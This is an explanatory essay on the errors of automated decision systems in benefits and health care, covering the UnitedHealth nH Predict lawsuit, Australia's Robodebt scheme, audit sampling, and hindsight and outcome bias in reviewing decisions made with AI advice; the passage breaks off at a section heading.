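A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, concerns both the reach of appeals and the role of software in denials. Relatives of two members who had died sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the program to help manage nursing-facility stays.

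The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care that patients still needed. They also allege that the company knew patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials but won about 90% of those appeals, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. If both figures are right, appeals reversed fewer than one denial in 500.

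Social media posts have described the 90% as the program's error rate. The complaint bases it on the share of challenged denials that were reversed, so it has the same weakness as any overturn rate. The 0.2% also looks low compared with the 18% that federal inspectors found for nursing-facility admissions. However, the lawsuit also covers decisions to end a stay that has already begun, which the inspectors' admission figures do not include.

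UnitedHealth Group says that only physicians deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not refuse it. A coordinator who doubts that a patient qualifies passes the case to one of about 122 physicians. The company says coordinators use nH Predict to plan patients' discharges and to help decide when to review a stay.

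Even on this account, the software could affect who loses coverage. If it predicts recovery in 14 days, a coordinator may review the stay then and refer the patient to a physician, who might otherwise have considered the case a week later. But the prediction counts as an automated decision only if it normally determined the outcome. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's predictions, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If proven, this would support the plaintiffs' claim that the predictions determined how long patients stayed, regardless of who signed the denial.

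Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that in June 2024, insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing-facility admission denials that naviHealth had issued, and that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own. These reversals don't settle the dispute over nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for admission decisions in May 2023. If so, the reversals suggest that naviHealth handled requests badly, but they are weak evidence about nH Predict. They also cast doubt on whether a physician's signature is an effective safeguard, as does a separate lawsuit over Cigna's bulk denials.

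Appealing may not be enough to get care covered. Gene Lokken, the first patient named in the class action against UnitedHealth Group, was a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms that appeals were made on his behalf and that the company did not cover his later care. His family paid for that care for almost a year, until he died.

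In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, based on UnitedHealthcare's written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court will consider whether the company kept that promise, rather than whether each patient qualified for more care. A verdict could establish how UnitedHealth used the software without revealing its error rate.

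On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a broad set of documents, some dating back to January 2017. They include analyses of nH Predict, projected savings from buying naviHealth, performance reviews and pay records of staff who handled these claims, and records of an internal AI review board. The company must also identify the coordinators and physicians who took part in denying care to 300 possible class members, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

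UnitedHealthcare argued that records from before July 2019, when it started using the program, were irrelevant. The magistrate disagreed, citing a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it adopted naviHealth and nH Predict. Earlier records could show what else changed at the same time. The law firm expects the documents to stay confidential, though some details may emerge as the case continues.

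In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. In August the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would effectively change a price filed with a regulator. They argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the company had missed the deadline by more than a year.

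In its answer of 4 September 2026, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations, pointed out that the court had not certified a class, and argued that patients cannot sue to the extent that they failed to complete the appeals process. If the court accepts that argument, people who did not appeal because they were ill or did not know they could may be unable to join the lawsuit.

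## Why can reviewing one case at a time miss an error that affects thousands?

A tribunal that hears an appeal usually sees one person's file. The file may show that the agency made a mistake in that case, but it rarely shows whether the agency made the same mistake in thousands of others.

### How an error looks in a single file

Suppose a benefit lets people earn $150 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar above that. A woman earns $600 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims the benefit for the other half. The agency's software spreads her annual earnings of $7,800 evenly over 26 fortnights, as MiDAS did with quarterly wages, and credits her with $300 in each. It then calculates that she was overpaid by $75 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and owes $975, when she actually owes nothing.

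A reviewer who checks the calculation will find no mistake, because the employer did report $7,800 and the arithmetic is correct. Nothing in the file contradicts the debt unless the file includes payslips or a record of the weeks she worked. If a clerk had typed $78,000 instead, the reviewer could have seen that the figure disagreed with the employer's report in the same file.

An error confined to one case often contradicts the rest of the file, because the rest is right. A systematic error can come from the same rule or data that the reviewer relies on, so the file may be consistent and still be wrong.

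Reviewers can see some systematic errors in a single case. If software fails to match two spellings of an employer's name, it may count the same wages twice, and a careful reviewer could notice the duplicate. But she couldn't tell from that file whether the software had made this mistake once or ten thousand times. She would probably correct the figure and move on to the next case.

*Technological Due Process*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, attributes this problem to automated systems combining individual decisions with rulemaking, which administrative law traditionally keeps separate. People contest their own cases at hearings, while agencies make general rules through a public process. A programmer who tells software to divide annual earnings by 26 has in effect made a general rule, but each person it affects sees only the decision in their own case.

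Officials who approve decisions in advance also miss an error when they apply the faulty rule themselves, as the Michigan investigators did when they relied on averaged wages. If 4,000 of the invented agency's 5,000 wrong decisions a year come from one faulty rule, approvers who apply that rule will approve all 4,000. Even if they catch 90% of the other 1,000 errors, they catch only 18% of the total, far below the 49% at which approval began to do less harm than appeals. A second approver with the same instructions would raise the share only to 19.8%.

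### How Robodebt turned annual earnings into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the averaging error nationwide. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview. The government adopted the scheme in its 2015–16 budget to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings, and planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme, and "the department" here refers to either one.

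For years before Robodebt, the department compared claimants' declared earnings with tax records. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year, contacted the claimant and, if that did not explain the difference, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the employer's total in the tax records was enough to create a debt. The software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.

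Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Justice Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that averaging income can give the right answer for someone on a steady wage, but can be wrong for casual workers and students, whose pay may vary.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from officials, who had previously gathered evidence that a debt existed, to recipients, who had to show that it didn't. Sometimes they needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. If someone did not reply, the software averaged their earnings and could add a 10% penalty. Some people confirmed their annual total online because it was correct, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it.

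About 60% of the people in a 2015 trial did not respond to the department. In September 2016, it still began sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The department had good evidence against the method before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but a method that almost never matches a proper calculation is a poor basis for demanding money. In-house lawyers also warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In their proposal to the cabinet, officials did not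 mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

The department's published figures also hid the problem. The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. But the 80% included debts calculated by averaging, whether or not the person owed them.

In 2017, after weeks of press reports about false debts, the minister responsible added a manual step before the software could average anyone's earnings. The department still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the next three financial years.

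Staff who handled many files could see that something was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process did not collect the information she needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. A year later she wrote to the head of the department. The Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. Approvers may therefore notice a pattern that a tribunal would miss, but this helps only if someone with authority over the rule listens.

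### Why hundreds of tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to Kyrou, between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as proof of a debt and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. The scheme continued for most of this period because of how the department handled the cases it lost.

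When the tribunal set aside a debt, the department did what the tribunal had ordered for that person, such as looking for better evidence of her earnings. It kept averaging everyone else's earnings because, it reasoned, some tribunal members still accepted the method. The tribunal's 431 rulings amount to about 0.1% of the number of people who eventually received government refunds, which was 381,000, so repaying the people who won cost very little compared with giving up averaging.

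First-tier hearings were also private, the department did not normally attend, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. A claimant who appealed in 2018 had no easy way to learn that the tribunal had rejected the same calculation many times before.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing, but it left two questions unanswered and did not attend. The department then decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but did not mention this to the tribunal in later cases. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The law required the head of the department to take account of relevant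 tribunal decisions, but nobody had told the head about these decisions.

The department also avoided bodies whose rulings would have been harder to ignore. Appealing to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In May 2018, department staff considered challenging one ruling but recommended against it because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

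When an agency drops or settles a case, the rule stays in force for everyone who did not appeal. Settling is often still fair, because a claimant who is owed money gets it sooner, and an agency that expects to lose should not keep her waiting to get a precedent. In the Netherlands, the rulings themselves were the obstacle, because courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. In Australia, many rulings were right, but each applied to only one person.

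A review of the whole scheme also missed the error at first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". That conclusion depends on the available information being enough to establish a debt, which was the point in dispute. The Ombudsman had asked for the department's legal advice. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that officials first withheld the 2014 warning, then sent it while falsely claiming they had changed the process to address it. Ministers later cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

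### The concession in 2019 and the settlements

Two women finally took the question to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton filed in February 2019, and government lawyers advised the department that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated the debt from other evidence and arrived at zero, hoping to end the case without defending averaging in court.

Deanna Amato sued in June. By then the department was seeking an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. The Solicitor-General said in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government settled Amato's case in November, this time with a court declaration that the data could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, 32 months after Carney's ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts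 based solely on averaged tax data.

A class action began on the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose the claim for the money it had taken, and the government promised refunds. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to about 400,000 people, or about A$280 each, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt scheme*. The claimants challenged the settlement after new evidence emerged at the Royal Commission. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring total repayments and compensation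 to A$2.4 billion.

Money could not repair all of the harm. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being subjected to the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Some officials knew by early 2015 that Robodebt's method might be unlawful, so the error was not entirely hidden. The case is stronger evidence that individual appeals can't force an agency to abandon a faulty rule if it prefers to lose a few cases. An agency that wanted to find its own errors would have had an easier task, and several methods could have helped it.

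### What a random audit can find

The earlier figure of a 95% chance of finding an error in 60 files is easy to derive. If 5% of decisions are wrong, each file drawn at random has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance that all 60 are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6%. The chance of at least one wrong decision is therefore:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954

A sample of 60 files works about as well for 5 million decisions as for 50,000. The number of files needed depends much more on the error rate. For the same 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, the auditor needs 299 files if 1% of decisions are wrong and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

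This calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every wrong decision she sees. If she recognises only a share s of them, the chance of finding at least one in n files is 1 − (1 − 0.05s)^n.

| Wrong decisions the auditor recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 60 files | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 59 |
| Half | 78% | 119 |
| One in five | 45% | 299 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

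The auditor in the last row checks averaged debts by averaging the earnings again, so she could read every file in the country and find nothing wrong. An auditor needs evidence the software did not use, such as payslips, and must check the decision against the law as well as the agency's instructions. With such evidence, a tiny sample would have been enough to reveal the error in Robodebt. If 95% of averaged debts differed from the proper amount, as in the 2014 comparison, a sample of two files would have had a 99.75% chance of including at least one incorrect debt.

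### Why one wrong decision does not reveal the cause

Suppose an auditor checks 60 files and finds one wrong decision, in which the software recorded $300 of earnings for a fortnight when the claimant did not work. The file alone may not show whether a clerk mistyped a date, the employer reported the wrong period, or the software averages everyone's pay.

She can't use the calculation above to choose between them, because the chance of finding at least one error is 95% whether a single fault produced all the wrong decisions or each was a separate slip.

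She would learn more from finding two errors of the same kind. But even if one fault causes all the errors, a sample of 60 has only about an 81% chance of containing two or more. If ten different faults each spoil 0.5% of decisions, the chance of finding at least two errors from any particular fault falls below 4%. She would need roughly 950 files to raise that chance to 95%.

Testing each explanation takes less work if the auditor chooses cases for the purpose. If she suspects averaging, she can draw 20 files of people who worked for only part of the year and recalculate their debts from payslips. Most of the 20 should be wrong if averaging caused the error, but only about one should be wrong if a clerk made an isolated slip, the same rate as in the agency's other files.

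She can also compare error rates between groups. In the earlier example, the software was wrong for everyone with two part-time jobs, who made up 2% of cases. A random sample of 60 has a 30% chance of including none of them. If the auditor samples people with two jobs separately, every file will contain the error, so she only has to recognise it in one and can then confirm it in the next few. Comparing people on steady wages with casual workers would probably have revealed the problem with Robodebt quickly.

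This method works only if someone thinks of the right groups and the agency records who belongs to them. It also requires error rates, because counting the people in each group who have debts can mislead. Casual workers may in fact misreport their income more often, since irregular earnings are hard to report correctly.

### Sorting the cases that an agency loses

An agency can learn from overturned decisions with little extra work, because a reviewer has already read the file and written down what was wrong. It can sort the decisions by the rule or data source the reviewer rejected. The Australian department had the material to do this. By April 2017, its appeals branch had compiled a list of tribunal cases about the online system, with summaries, and sent it to the department's chief lawyer. According to the Attorney-General's Department, she later accepted that she had failed to set up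 a system for monitoring the legal issues these cases raised.

To judge whether a practice causes errors, reviewers need to compare how often it appears in overturned decisions and in upheld ones. If an agency averages earnings in 76% of its decisions, averaging will appear in about 76% of the overturned ones even if it does no harm. Michigan's unemployment agency found that 72% of its reversed fraud findings had averaged wages. This suggested that averaging was a cause, but the figure would have been more informative alongside the share for upheld findings.

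A reviewer's reasons can reveal more than how many decisions are overturned. If a tribunal explains that an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight, that reasoning applies equally to people who never appealed, even though the overturn rate among those who did may not. A single well-reasoned ruling may therefore be enough to start an investigation.

A ruling in one case can correct the error in others only if it reaches someone who can change the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department identify significant tribunal cases and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal publish them. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

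Parliament replaced the tribunal in 2024. As Kyrou describes the new law, the new tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems in its cases, and the tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. It can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can decide important questions, and other members who are not judges must take its decisions into account in similar cases. The law also revived the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that had lost its funding in the same 2015–16 budget that introduced Robodebt.

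Kyrou believes that these measures would have exposed the problem by about March 2017. He concedes that the department could still have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by offering the claimant a good settlement. Even then, the president could have warned ministers and asked the Council to investigate, and Parliament would have received the Council's report. The measures make a faulty rule harder to hide, but they don't oblige a minister to change it.

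### Test cases and class actions

In a test case, a claimant and her lawyers choose a dispute about the rule itself and ask a court to decide whether the rule is lawful. The answer can then apply to everyone in the same position. But the agency can remove the reason for a ruling by paying the claimant, as the Australian department tried to do with Masterton. Lawyers can respond by bringing another case. Amato's lawsuit followed four months after Masterton's, and the declaration that came with its settlement had a wider effect that hundreds of tribunal rulings had not had.

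A class action makes this tactic more expensive because the agency can't end the case by paying one person. It also covers people who never noticed the error or were too ill to appeal. But it doesn't necessarily cover everyone a faulty rule has harmed. Michigan's class settlement, for example, left out many of the people its agency had wrongly accused.

Neither kind of lawsuit finds errors quickly. Lawyers must first suspect a pattern, often after seeing several clients with the same complaint, and someone has to pay them. By the time a court could rule on Robodebt, the scheme had been running in some form for four years. An audit of a few dozen files could have raised the same question within weeks, though only a court could force the government to accept the answer.

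### Does internal quality assurance make decisions more accurate?

Many agencies that decide cases in bulk have quality assurance programs, in which experienced staff check a sample of decisions. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), tested whether one such program worked. They also used interviews and internal documents to trace the history of quality assurance at three American federal agencies, which handle disability benefits, immigration cases and veterans' benefits.

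The test used more than 500,000 cases from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans who have been refused benefits. The Board selected draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of specially chosen lawyers, who corrected legal errors before the decisions were issued. The review was meant to reduce the number of cases that veterans took to court and the court sent back. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been similar in every other respect, so any difference in outcomes could be attributed to the review.

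The reviewed cases had no better outcomes. Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board used the program mainly to reassure Congress and other overseers by appearing accurate.

This is strong evidence about that program, since few studies of oversight select cases at random and cover so many. It is also evidence about checking decisions before they take effect, because the lawyers read drafts. But the study measured success by what happened in the courts, so it may have missed improvements in cases that veterans did not pursue. People made the Board's decisions, so the result may not carry over to automated ones.

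The study also tested only one use of a random sample, which was to correct the drafts in it. Reviewers who read 5% of drafts can remove at most 5% of the errors this way, however good they are. They could also use the sample to find out which rules the Board keeps misapplying, and so improve the other 95% of drafts. The failure of the first approach is only weak evidence about whether the second would work.

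Ames and colleagues call for a combination of court rulings, scrutiny by outside groups and better internal management, because they think neither agencies nor courts can fix the problem alone. They base their proposals on a pilot that Ames designed when he headed the Board's quality review office. Marcus, another member of the team, applies the argument to the civil courts in a forthcoming article with two other colleagues. *The New Due Process* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, 2027) argues that due process should cover how courts manage accuracy across all their cases, as well as the procedures they offer to people able to use them.

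## Does knowing how things turned out distort review?

Someone who reviews a decision after it has taken effect often knows how it turned out, which an approver can't know. A bad result may be the first sign of a bad decision, but it can also make a reasonable decision look careless.

Suppose a hospital's triage software estimates that a man with chest pain has a 2% chance of dying within a month, and sends him home. He dies four days later.

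Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. A reviewer with this bias thinks the man's symptoms indicated a risk of 10% or 20%. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. A reviewer with this bias may accept that the risk was 2% and that the hospital is right to send home patients at that risk, but still rate the decision lower than if the man had lived.

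A record of the 2% estimate would be evidence against the first reviewer, but it would not change the second reviewer's mind, because she doesn't dispute the figure.

### How much more foreseeable an event seems afterwards

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence saying how the event had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times across four events, with 80 to 100 students each time.

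On average, students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks, and students who read of a British victory thought this mattered more than those who read of a Gurkha victory.

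Some of this could be reasonable, as Fischhoff acknowledged, because the result of a war may teach people something about that kind of war. His second experiment is harder to explain this way. He asked 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have done without it. The ending still raised their estimates by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than before. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the ending. Those who knew the ending themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. A reviewer has a similar task, because she must judge what someone else could have foreseen.

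In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight bias could change a legal verdict. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

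Some students heard evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood, on whether a city should hire an operator. The others heard it at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the students at the trial to consider only what the city had known when it decided. At the hearing, 24% of students wanted to hire the operator, while 57% of those at the trial held the city liable for not hiring one.

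The evidence allowed students to estimate the risk as above or below 10%, and the two most common estimates were 5% and 15%. A modest change in the estimate could therefore reverse the verdict. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the setting may also have contributed, because a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues successfully replicated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people. Seda and colleagues, whose 2025 attempt was one of the failures, concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. However, Kamin and Rachlinski cite other studies that found the bias in surgeons, physicians and voters. The evidence that hindsight bias exists is therefore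 stronger than the evidence that it is as large as Fischhoff found.

### Rating the same decision by its result

To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to stop people from changing their view of the risk after they learn the outcome. Baron and Hershey did this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) by stating the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

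Students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. The average was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across the experiment's 15 medical cases, the 20 students rated decisions that ended well 0.70 higher than identical ones that ended badly.

The experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still gave higher ratings to decisions that ended well.

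The students might have suspected that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with 40 people, using gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, which left the gambler nothing to overlook. A man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

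The effect in the medical cases was smaller. In two later experiments, good outcomes raised the ratings of medical decisions by about three to five points on the same 60-point range. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and again found outcome bias. They showed the good and bad outcomes to different people, so participants could not repeat an earlier rating, as many of the original students said they had done.

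Experienced professionals show a similar effect. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) describes a study in which 112 anaesthesiologists judged the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. This change significantly affected ratings in 15 of the 21 cases. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury was made temporary.

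These shifts are large, given that the reviewers saw the same care, but the experiment did not separate the two biases. An anaesthesiologist who read about a permanent injury may have thought the danger had been more obvious, or may have thought it no more obvious but judged the care more harshly. Either would be a problem for a hospital that relies on colleagues to review each other's cases.

### When the reviewer also knows what the software recommended

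If a person overrides software and a patient is harmed, a reviewer may learn that the software was right. Several recent experiments have studied this situation with mock jurors, volunteers who judge an invented case as if they were on a jury.

In a 2025 experiment, more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They considered the radiologist more culpable if AI had found the abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist gained little protection if the AI had missed it too, according to the notes for the medical podcast Code & Cure.

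Jurors who judge a radiologist more harshly for dismissing a correct warning are not necessarily biased, because the radiologist had the warning before deciding and should have had a reason to reject it. But how much the warning should have counted depends on how often the software's flags are false alarms. If only 10 of every 100 scans it flags show a real abnormality, a radiologist will often be right to dismiss a flag. A juror who sees only the flag that proved correct has no way of knowing how often the others are wrong.

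In the same experiment, some participants also saw the AI's error rates. This made them less severe towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

A 2026 follow-up varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two, although the radiologist missed the same abnormality in both cases. Evidence of a careful process can therefore soften people's judgement of a bad outcome. However, a second reading takes up time that the software was meant to save.

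*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) uses answers collected in 2023 from 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was to follow or override AI advice on chemotherapy for a patient with ovarian cancer. The treatment harmed the patient in every version of the case.

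| Dose the doctor gave | What the AI had recommended | Americans | Germans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | A nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | The same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | The standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Americans rated the same dose 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it, whether it was standard or not. Germans' ratings rose by a similar amount for the standard dose but hardly at all for the nonstandard one. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians thought a nonstandard dose was more reasonable if the AI had recommended it.

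These differences are all less than one point, and most participants in every group probably thought the doctor's decision was at least defensible. The experiment shows which decisions people excuse after harm, but it can't measure outcome bias because Ella doesn't recover in any version. Measuring how much the harm itself affected people's judgments would require an otherwise identical version with a good outcome.

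People also sometimes blame the software, which cannot be sued. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, and 36% of the participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told all the participants that AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that deployed it, the user and the victim.

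Where participants had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted it. Reviewers who have to name a person may therefore blame someone for a fault they had first attributed to software.

### What a review of bad outcomes never sees

Baron and Hershey remark that governments rarely set up inquiries into decisions that turn out well. A hospital that reviews only deaths similarly misses any poor decisions that patients survived.

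Suppose triage software sends home 10,000 patients a year. In 500 cases it overlooks an abnormal blood test and should have kept the patient in. Of these 500 patients, 5% die, compared with 0.2% of the others.

| Decision | Patients who die | Patients who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the blood test | 25 | 475 |
| Sound | 19 | 9,481 |

A committee that reviews all 44 deaths can find at most 25 of the 500 bad decisions. It doesn't review the other 475 because those patients survived. The committee also examines 19 sound decisions, which hindsight and outcome bias may lead it to condemn.

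People who expect this kind of review have a reason to make defensive decisions. Suppose a doctor must approve each decision to send a patient home, and the hospital investigates deaths at home but not infections caught on the ward. If 3 in every 1,000 low-risk patients would die at home and 5 would die of infections if they stayed, sending them home is safer, but the doctor is less likely to be criticized if she keeps them in. Kamin and Rachlinski similarly predict that people who expect courts to judge accidents with hindsight will spend too much on precautions.

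Officials who approve decisions defensively favor the error that is less likely to come to light. If a benefits agency investigates every fraud its staff missed but seldom hears from people it wrongly accused, approving a fraud finding is the safe choice for an official.

When software makes a recommendation, agreeing with it may be the safe choice. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, told Radiology Business that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". That incentive would add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The law may strengthen the incentive. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a clinician who relies on an officially recommended system will normally be within reasonable practice even if its prediction is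 wrong, provided the clinician respects the system's known limits.

It is less clear that radiologists behave this way. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overrode a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only four said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the tool had called it negative. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports interviews with staff in Britain's National Health Service before and after the introduction of software that prioritises chest X-rays. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable doing so. Both studies relied on self-reports, and neither measured how often radiologists deferred to the software when it was wrong.

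### When an outcome is evidence

Ignoring outcomes altogether would waste information. In the triage example, 5% of all decisions were bad, but 25 of the 44 decisions that ended in death were bad (57%). A death is therefore a good reason to review the decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises American courts for having no consistent approach to using outcomes as evidence of how well someone decided.

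An outcome is most informative when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A patient's death, for example, makes it more likely that the doctor noticed the patient looked grey but didn't write it down. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes. They call the influence of a result a bias only when people already have all the relevant information and still let the result affect their rating of the decision.

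This makes outcomes less useful for judging a single decision by software, if the hospital has kept a full record of the data the software had. If the record shows that the software had the blood test and failed to use it, the death is no further evidence against that decision. If the software used all the relevant data and followed a sound rule, the death doesn't make the decision a bad one.

Outcomes across many cases can still show that the rule is unsound. If the software estimates a 2% risk of death for each of 1,000 patients, about 20 deaths would be expected. If 60 die, the estimates are almost certainly too low, even if each decision looked reasonable given the estimate. A reviewer who treats every death as bad luck would miss the error.

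In benefits cases, the harm is often poor evidence of whether the decision was correct. A woman's eviction after her benefit stopped shows how much she needed the money, but not whether she was eligible for it. The eviction should affect how quickly the agency reviews her case and what it does to repair the harm, but not whether the reviewer thinks the software calculated her earnings correctly.

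### Which remedies work

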